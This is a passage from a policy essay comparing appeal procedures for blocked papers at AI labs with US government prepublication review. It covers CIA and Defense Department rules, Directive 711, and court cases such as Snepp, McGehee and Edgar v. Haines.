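Federal scientists have had rules aimed more directly at publication. In January 2023, the White House issued a model policy under which agencies were to clear scientific work without unreasonable delay. They could not suppress it without a scientific, legal or security justification, so embarrassment was not a valid reason. In a May 2025 executive order, the president told agencies to return to their pre-2021 policies for the time being, which shows how easily a new administration can withdraw such protections.

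The model policy left each agency to decide how many days "timely" meant. A deadline helps an author only if missing it has a consequence. In some settings federal employees can publish as private individuals, with a disclaimer that the views are their own, and work they write as part of their duties has no US copyright. An AI lab owns its researchers' papers, so its authors need an explicit default for missed deadlines, like the one proposed earlier for reviewers who don't respond. Some government authors can also go to court when an agency refuses clearance, which an AI lab's employees generally cannot do.

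### The cost of allowing appeals

An appeal can expose dangerous information to more people, and executives might object to it for that reason. If each person has a 99% chance of keeping a secret, which is Conjecture's illustrative figure, adding a panel of three to the eleven readers in the earlier five-tier process would raise the chance of a leak from about 10% to about 13%. The lab can avoid much of this increase by choosing panel members who have already read the paper's dangerous parts but did not vote on it, or by showing the panel only the disputed passages. Most disputes over commercial or reputational grounds involve no hazardous information. An author who cannot appeal may also take the complaint to the press, which would reach far more people than a panel.

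The objection that appeals slow decisions is weaker. An appeal begins only after a refusal, so it cannot delay a paper that the lab would otherwise have released. Appeals do take reviewers' time. If a lab refused ten papers a year, every author appealed and three people spent six hours on each case, appeals would take 180 hours a year, or four to five weeks of one person's work. Allowing ten working days to file an appeal and ten to decide it would keep disputes short. A conference deadline might require a faster answer, but if the paper contains no hazard, the authors can submit it on time and withdraw it if they lose the appeal.

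A more serious problem is that authors appeal refusals but nobody appeals approvals, so each appeal gives a harmful paper another chance to be published. The table extends the earlier voting model. It assumes that one judge makes the first decision, the author always appeals a refusal, and everyone's errors are independent. The harmful paper is half a standard deviation below zero and the beneficial one is half a standard deviation above.

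| Who can reverse a refusal | Harmful paper released | Beneficial paper blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 31% | 31% |
| One new judge | 52% | 10% |
| A majority of three new judges | 47% | 7% |
| Three new judges, only if all agree | 33% | 21% |

An appeal to one new judge rescues two-thirds of the beneficial papers that the first judge wrongly blocked, but a harmful paper is then released more than half the time. If three judges must all agree to reverse a refusal, appeals still rescue a third of those beneficial papers and raise the release rate for harmful papers by only about two percentage points.

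A lab can set different appeal rules depending on why it blocked the paper. If the reason was commercial or reputational, approval from one person who wasn't involved in the original decision is enough, because a mistaken release would lose the company some money or embarrass it. If the reason was a serious hazard, an appeal panel should have to agree unanimously before the lab releases the paper. The author should be able to appeal each refusal once, and again if the facts change, for example if another group publishes the same method or a software maker fixes the flaw the paper describes.

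## Government prepublication review and its appeals in court

US government employees who have handled classified information must show certain writings to their agency before anyone outside the government sees them. Courts have ruled on this prepublication review since 1972, and no other system for reviewing employees' publications has been litigated as much. The review mainly covers private writing, often by former employees, such as a retired spy's memoir. An AI researcher's paper usually belongs to the employer, so labs can copy much of the procedure without giving their researchers the same rights.

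### The CIA's procedure

Everyone who joins the CIA signs a lifelong secrecy agreement. Current and former officers and contractors must submit anything about intelligence that they intend to make public, according to the CIA's web page for authors, *Prepublication Classification Review Board*. This includes novels, CVs, speeches and tattoos, but not works on unrelated subjects such as gardening. They need approval before showing a draft to an editor, a co-author or a relative.

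The material goes to the CIA's Publications Review Board, whose staff work out which parts of the CIA and which other agencies have a stake in the contents, then ask for their views, according to Intelligence Community News' *How the CIA’s Publications Review Board safeguards the nation*.

The CIA's *AR 6-2 Agency Prepublication Review of Certain Material Prepared for Public Dissemination* (2010), a regulation the agency has since replaced, describes in more detail how the board reached decisions. Senior representatives of the main departments sat on the board, along with a nonvoting legal adviser. If the chair disagreed with the member whose department owned the information, the chair had 15 days to take the dispute to a superior, who had another 15 to take it to the Associate Deputy Director. The text stayed unpublished in the meantime. If nobody escalated the dispute in time, the position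 of the department that owned the information stood.

For former staff, the board could refuse only classified information, and it could not refuse a text solely because it embarrassed the agency. For current employees, the CIA could also refuse anything that might impair their work, interfere with the agency's functions or harm foreign relations. It presumed that nearly all personal writing on current foreign affairs would interfere with those functions. Current employees also needed a supervisor's agreement.

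An author could ask the board to reconsider, then had 30 days to appeal to the Associate Deputy Director. The appeal first went through the departments that had objected, and their heads recommended whether to change the decision.

In July 2024 the Director of National Intelligence issued Directive 711, which sets common prepublication review rules for all US intelligence agencies. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *Clarification of Requirement Included in Intelligence Community Directive 711* contains the directive and a later memo explaining it. Agencies should try to finish a review within 30 business days, or 90 days for a book, and must explain any delay beyond 30 business days. They must record a reason for every decision. One official makes the final decision and a different one hears appeals. Authors may appeal within 60 business days, and agencies should try to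 answer within 30.

These are targets, and the directive expressly gives authors no right to enforce them. In August 2026 the CIA still warned on its web page that even a routine review might take "several weeks to months", and the page did not mention appeals. An author who loses the internal appeal can sue in federal court.

### The Defense Department's procedure

The Department of Defense's *Directive-type Memorandum 24-005* (2024) requires current and former staff, service members and contractors to submit private writing for review if it contains official department information and relates to national security, or if a non-disclosure agreement requires it. Most current staff send it to the part of the department where they work. Former staff may send it to their last office or to the central Defense Office of Prepublication and Security Review. Authors must submit the complete final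 text themselves, not through a lawyer or publisher.

The central office aims to review a speech in 5 business days, an article in 15, a technical paper in 20 and a book in 120. Silence never counts as approval. Instead, long delays move up the ranks:

- If an office consulted on the text will need more than 120 business days, someone of at least a colonel's rank, or the civilian equivalent, must explain why in writing by day 100.
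- Beyond 180 days, a general, admiral or senior civilian executive must approve an extension by day 150, with a plan for finishing.
- Beyond 240 days, an official of the same rank must justify the delay to the department's director of administration by day 200.

This gives senior people a reason to clear the backlog, but the thresholds suit books. A technical paper with a 20-day target could be 80 business days late before anyone had to explain the delay in writing.

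Reviewers can clear a text, require or recommend changes, or refuse it. Where possible, they offer alternative wording. If an author makes all the required and recommended changes in good faith, the department does not penalize them if the text later turns out to contain a secret that the reviewers missed. This protection gives cautious authors a reason to take part in the review.

An author can ask for reconsideration within 30 days, and can appeal within 60 days to the director responsible for counterintelligence, law enforcement and security. To appeal, the author has to show that the government has officially released, acknowledged or declassified the information, and newspaper articles are not enough. Arguing that the information was always harmless and should never have been secret does not meet this requirement. The memo sets no deadline for the director's answer, which the author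 needs before going to court.

| Step | CIA | Defense Department |
|---|---|---|
| Who submits | Current and former officers and contractors | Current and former staff, service members and contractors |
| Where | Prepublication Classification Review Board | The author's own or last office, or the central review office |
| Target | 30 business days; 90 days for a book | 5 to 20 business days; 120 for a book |
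| Compulsory cuts | Classified information; the 2010 rules added wider grounds for current staff | Classified or legally protected information, or an identifiable risk to national security |
| Internal appeal | Within 60 business days, to an official who did not make the decision | Within 60 days, to a senior security official |
| Court | Federal court | Federal court, only after the internal appeal |

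The Defense Department's rules are less settled than they appear in the table. In September 2025, when it began calling itself the Department of War, the department extended the temporary memo until 8 November 2026, according to its *Directive-Type Memorandums*. A permanent policy was supposed to have replaced the two older instructions, but the department's *DoW Issuances* still listed them in September 2026. If the memo has lapsed, authors are back under those instructions, which set looser standards for what to submit.

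The Department of Defense's public advice is also out of date. In July 2026 the department was still telling authors to submit work on "subjects of significant concern" to the department, a phrase it had dropped in its 2024 memo. An author who read both could not easily tell which to follow.

### Marchetti, Snepp and McGehee

Victor Marchetti, a former CIA officer, was planning a non-fiction book about the agency when the government went to court to make him submit the manuscript for review. In *United States v. Marchetti* (1972), the federal appeals court for the Fourth Circuit upheld his secrecy agreement but limited the CIA's power under it. The court held that the First Amendment did not allow the agency to censor information that was unclassified or that the government had officially disclosed. The CIA had to respond promptly, and the judges thought 30 days should be the maximum. Marchetti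 could ask a court to review any refusal.

Judicial review was limited. The author had to sue, and the judges would check whether information was classified and still secret, but not whether it should have been classified. Marchetti's book appeared in 1974 with blank spaces where the CIA had made cuts.

Frank Snepp published *Decent Interval*, about the CIA's last days in South Vietnam, without submitting it for review. In *Snepp v. United States* (1980), the government conceded for the purposes of the case that the book contained no classified information, but the U.S. Supreme Court still held that he had broken a duty of trust by publishing without clearance. The Court placed his earnings in a constructive trust, so the law treated the money as the government's.

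An appeals court had proposed that the government prove its losses and seek damages instead. The Supreme Court rejected this because proving the harm might have meant revealing more secrets in court, according to *Snepp v. United States*, published by the Free Speech Center at MTSU. The vote was 6 to 3, and the dissenters objected that the majority was punishing Snepp for a book that disclosed nothing he had a duty to keep secret.

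Under *Snepp*, the duty to submit a text for review applies whether or not the text is dangerous. There is a good argument for this rule: an author who has seen only part of an operation may not realise that a harmless-looking detail would expose an informant, and the informant may be dead by the time a court finds out. But the rule also lets the agency delay texts it has no right to censor.

*McGehee v. Casey* (1983) settled how closely judges should check a refusal. Ralph McGehee, another former CIA officer, had written an article accusing the agency of spreading false information about El Salvador, and the CIA had cut parts of it as secret. The federal appeals court in Washington held that judges must decide for themselves whether the CIA had good reason to classify the passages. The agency had to explain its deletions with "reasonable specificity" and show a logical connection between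 each one and the reason for secrecy. If it did, the judges would defer to its expertise on the likely harm from publication.

McGehee lost because the court found the CIA's explanations good enough. The ruling still helps authors, because an agency that expects a judge to review its reasons has to prepare them. Bailey notes in a law journal article that an author who wins may also recover legal fees from the government.

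### John Bolton's book

John Bolton, President Trump's former national security adviser, submitted his memoir to the National Security Council in December 2019. Ellen Knight, the career official in charge of the review, spent months negotiating changes with him. By late April 2020 she had concluded that the manuscript no longer contained classified information. She never sent him written clearance because Michael Ellis, a political appointee, began a second review and decided that the manuscript was still classified in part.

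Bolton went ahead without the letter. The government sued in June, a week before publication, and asked for an order stopping the book. Judge Royce Lamberth refused because the publisher had already shipped more than 200,000 copies and an order could no longer keep the contents secret. But he thought Bolton had probably broken his agreements, and in October he let the government's claim to the profits continue. Meanwhile, Knight alleged through her lawyer that White House appointees had interfered in the review for political reasons.

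The Justice Department dropped the case in June 2021, under a new president, and Bolton kept his earnings. No court ruled on Knight's allegation. Bolton's 2025 indictment concerned notes he had allegedly shared with relatives, not the publication of the book.

Both agencies and authors can cite the Bolton case. Bolton's haste took the decision away from the court, which is what agencies fear. But if Knight is right, the government had finished an honest review and then started another because it disliked the result. A rule requiring the first reviewer to send the author a written conclusion on the day it was reached would have made that much harder.

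### Edgar v. Haines

In 2019 five former employees challenged the whole prepublication review system at the CIA, the Defense Department, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. They argued that nobody could tell what they had to submit, that reviewers had too much discretion, and that the agencies had no binding deadlines. The ACLU's *Edgar CA4 Opening Brief* (2020), filed on their behalf, called both the submission and the review standards vague and overbroad.

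In *Edgar v. Haines* (2021), Judge Niemeyer wrote the Fourth Circuit's unanimous opinion against the five plaintiffs, but the court accepted that they had suffered a real injury. Some had stopped writing about certain subjects because of the review. The court rejected the government's argument that nobody could reasonably feel deterred, and found the plaintiffs' allegations sufficient to show that the rules would discourage a person "of ordinary firmness" from speaking.

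The authors lost their constitutional challenge. The court reasoned that they had given up the right to contest the requirement itself by voluntarily signing agreements to submit their work. That left only the question of whether the agencies applied the requirement reasonably, a test the court took from *Snepp*.

Niemeyer compared the system to a funnel. It takes in a wide range of writing, because reviewers can catch accidental disclosures only in texts they receive, but they cut only the passages with protected information. A vague rule about what to submit therefore does less harm than a vague rule about what to delete, and the court thought the rules on deletion were mostly clear, since information is either classified or not.

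The authors also complained that agencies cut facts newspapers had already published. The court answered that a former official may confirm a reported secret by repeating it. A foreign government that doubts a journalist's anonymous source might believe the person who ran the operation.

The court conceded that a slow review could hold back lawful speech until it interested only historians. But each agency had target times for review, and the complaint described only a few books that were delayed. The authors were challenging the whole system rather than a particular review, so those few examples were not enough.

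The reasoning about irreversible disclosure is strong. The claim that the standard for cuts is clear is weaker, because the government decides both what is classified and what to cut. Two government reviewers read Bolton's manuscript and disagreed.

Press groups urged the Supreme Court to take the case. They argued that *Snepp* should not govern today's much larger review system, according to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *Edgar v. Haines (formerly Edgar v. Ratcliffe)*. The Court declined on 23 May 2022, which left the Fourth Circuit's ruling in place without endorsing it. Authors can still sue over an individual refusal or delay.

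### Delay and uneven treatment

ClearanceJobs reports that the government received fewer than 100 manuscripts a year early in the prepublication review system's history, and that the average later passed 3,000. It also cites a 2015 CIA overview in which the average reviewer inspected and researched more than 736 pages a day, or about 39 seconds a page over eight hours. Either the figure includes a lot of skimming or reviewers have very little time to decide whether a detail is dangerous.

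The best-documented delays concern books. The first four entries in this table come from the authors' allegations in *Edgar*, which the court did not test. The last comes from government records that the website The Black Vault obtained and described in *New Documents Detail Slow, Multi-Agency Vetting of Skinwalkers at the Pentagon*.

| Author | Reviewers | Time | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
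| Timothy Edgar | Office of the Director of National Intelligence, CIA, NSA | About 3 months | He accepted the cuts to avoid delay and stay on good terms |
| Richard Immerman | Office of the Director of National Intelligence, CIA | About 6 months | After he appealed, about 80% of the deleted material appeared |
| Melvin Goodman | CIA | 11 months | His earlier books had typically taken under 2 months |
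| Mark Fallon | Defense Department | About 7 months | He believed the cuts protected the CIA from embarrassment |
| James Lacatski and co-authors | Defense Department and others | More than a year | The agencies apparently had no substantive objection |

If Immerman's account is right, agencies demanded cuts that they could not defend on a second review, and an appeal entirely inside the government corrected most of them. Edgar had similar complaints but did not appeal, so his cuts stood. Authors who expect to submit another book for review may choose not to appeal, so the appeal rate is a poor measure of how many refusals are wrong.

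Another of the five, Anuradha Bhagwati, published a memoir about sexism and sexual violence in the Marine Corps without submitting it for review, so the government could not check it first. This is a drawback of a system that authors distrust.

Several authors have sued over the wait. ClearanceJobs' *Former CIA Operations Officer Says DoD Prepublication Review Taking Too Long* (2021) reports a suit brought by Richard Lawless. In another case, ClearanceJobs pointed out that the complaint gave two dates for when the author, Kennedy, had submitted her manuscript, so she had been waiting either 8 months or 20. Most people who sue have had unusually bad experiences, and there are no comparable public figures for the thousands of CVs, speeches and articles that agencies also review.

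Some delay comes from the number of agencies involved. Directive 711 requires the agency that received the manuscript to wait for all the agencies' responses before sending a single answer. This spares the author contradictory instructions, but it also means waiting for the slowest review. If three agencies must respond, each is on time for 80% of manuscripts, and their delays are independent, all three will be on time for only 51% of manuscripts.

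The Defense Department has responded to delays partly by asking for books earlier. In 2021 it asked authors to submit them at least 30 working days before publication, and since 2024 it has asked for 120. In September 2025 it warned that book reviews were taking several months because submissions had increased. A realistic date is more useful to a publisher than one the office routinely misses, but the longer lead time does not make reviews faster.

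Evidence of favoured treatment is harder to interpret. Matt Bissonnette, a former Navy SEAL who described the raid that killed Osama bin Laden, published without review and agreed in 2016 to give up more than $6 million. Leon Panetta, a former CIA director, reportedly let his publisher start editing his memoir before the agency had cleared it, and faced no known penalty. Both apparently broke the rules on sharing a draft, but Panetta submitted his book and got approval before it went on sale, so the cases are not equivalent. Goodman and Fallon suspected that reviewers were sparing the CIA embarrassment, but they based this on their own reading of the cuts.

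Congress responded to the complaints in 2017. In material accompanying its annual intelligence legislation, it asked the Director of National Intelligence to produce a common policy within 180 days that would lead to timely, reasoned and impartial decisions and allow appeals. The resulting policy, Directive 711, came about seven years later. It requires reviews to be "free from political or policy bias", and agencies must report the dates and outcomes of reviews and appeals to the Director's office every year. It also provides for an audit of each agency at least every five years. It does not require anyone to publish the figures, so outsiders still cannot check whether the targets work.

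Just Security's *The New Intelligence Community Directive on Prepublication Review* welcomed important reforms but criticised the lack of firm deadlines. Some authors also read the directive as requiring them to submit practically everything, because it asked what a "fully-informed person" might think and no author is fully informed. Under the later memo, numbered in a 2025 series, authors need not submit a text if they have a factual basis for believing that a reasonable, informed professional would not consider it classified. This addresses part of the vagueness complaint that the Fourth Circuit had rejected.

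### What a lab can copy

Most of the useful procedure doesn't depend on special government power. A lab could, for example, adopt almost the same rule as the Department of Justice's *28 CFR 17.18 Prepublication Review*, which allows 30 working days for a review and 15 days for an appeal, and directs reviewers to leave unclassified statements alone even if they are embarrassing or critical.

| Feature | In government | At an AI lab |
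|---|---|---|
| Deadlines | Targets in agency rules | Can copy, and should add a consequence for missing them |
| Written reasons | Agencies must record them | Can copy, and should give them to the author |
| Limited ground | Mainly classified information, for private writing | Can copy for hazards, with separate rules for trade secrets |
| Separate appeal official | Directive 711 requires one | Can copy |
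| Protection after clearance | No departmental penalty for a secret the reviewers missed | Can copy |
| Constitutional limits | The First Amendment | Do not bind a private employer |
| Outside check on the reason | A judge can examine it | No court reviews a hazard judgement as such |

Labs would find it hard to copy the limited ground for removing material. Government reviewers work from a classification system with three levels, based on whether disclosure could cause damage, serious damage or "exceptionally grave" damage to national security. Someone has usually marked the information before the author writes about it. Labs have no equivalent system for dangerous research, so a rule that reviewers may remove only "hazardous" material would leave reviewers more discretion than the rules in *Edgar* did. Before adopting such a rule, a lab would need a written list of the kinds of detail it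 withholds, such as working attack code.

*McGehee* offers a good standard for a lab's own appeals. The appeals panel could check whether the reviewer has connected each deleted passage to a specific harm, and defer to the reviewer's expertise only if so. A reason such as "This step lets a reader bypass a safeguard that three companies rely on" might pass, while "This could be misused" would fail.

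The First Amendment restricts the government, not private companies such as AI labs. In *Marchetti*, the court limited secrecy agreements because the CIA was using state power to censor a citizen, so a researcher at a private lab cannot rely on the case to publish unclassified work.

A government employee's official report, the closest equivalent to an AI lab's paper, gets weaker protection than a memoir. The Supreme Court held in *Garcetti v. Ceballos* (2006) that the First Amendment does not protect public employees from discipline by their employer for what they say as part of their official duties. The CIA's 2010 regulation offered an appeal only for personal works, and Directive 711 and the Defense Department's memo also deal with private writing. These rules may therefore give a government scientist whose official report is blocked no more recourse than an AI researcher has.

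A lab's dispute can still reach court. If a researcher posts a blocked paper, the company may sue for breach of contract or theft of trade secrets, and a judge would decide whether the agreement is valid and whether the information is secret. If the company fires the researcher, a judge may have to decide whether a whistleblower law forbids the firing. In either case, the judge might hear evidence about the paper's dangers but would not decide whether the lab was right to call it hazardous.

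A lab could give its researchers more than the law requires by writing the review procedure into their contracts, so that they could enforce a promised deadline or an independent appeal. Money would be a poor remedy for a missed conference, so the contract could name an arbitrator who is already cleared to read confidential work and has the power to order a decision. Few companies are likely to volunteer for this, but it is the closest private substitute for the judge in *McGehee*.

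Some AI researchers may need approval from both the government and their lab. Directive 711 covers people in industry who have held access to classified intelligence, and the Defense Department's rules cover its contractors. If a lab employee with a security clearance writes a paper that might draw on classified work, both the government and the lab must clear it. The lab could still decline to publish a paper the government had cleared, and the employee could not use the lab's approval as a defence if the paper contained classified information.
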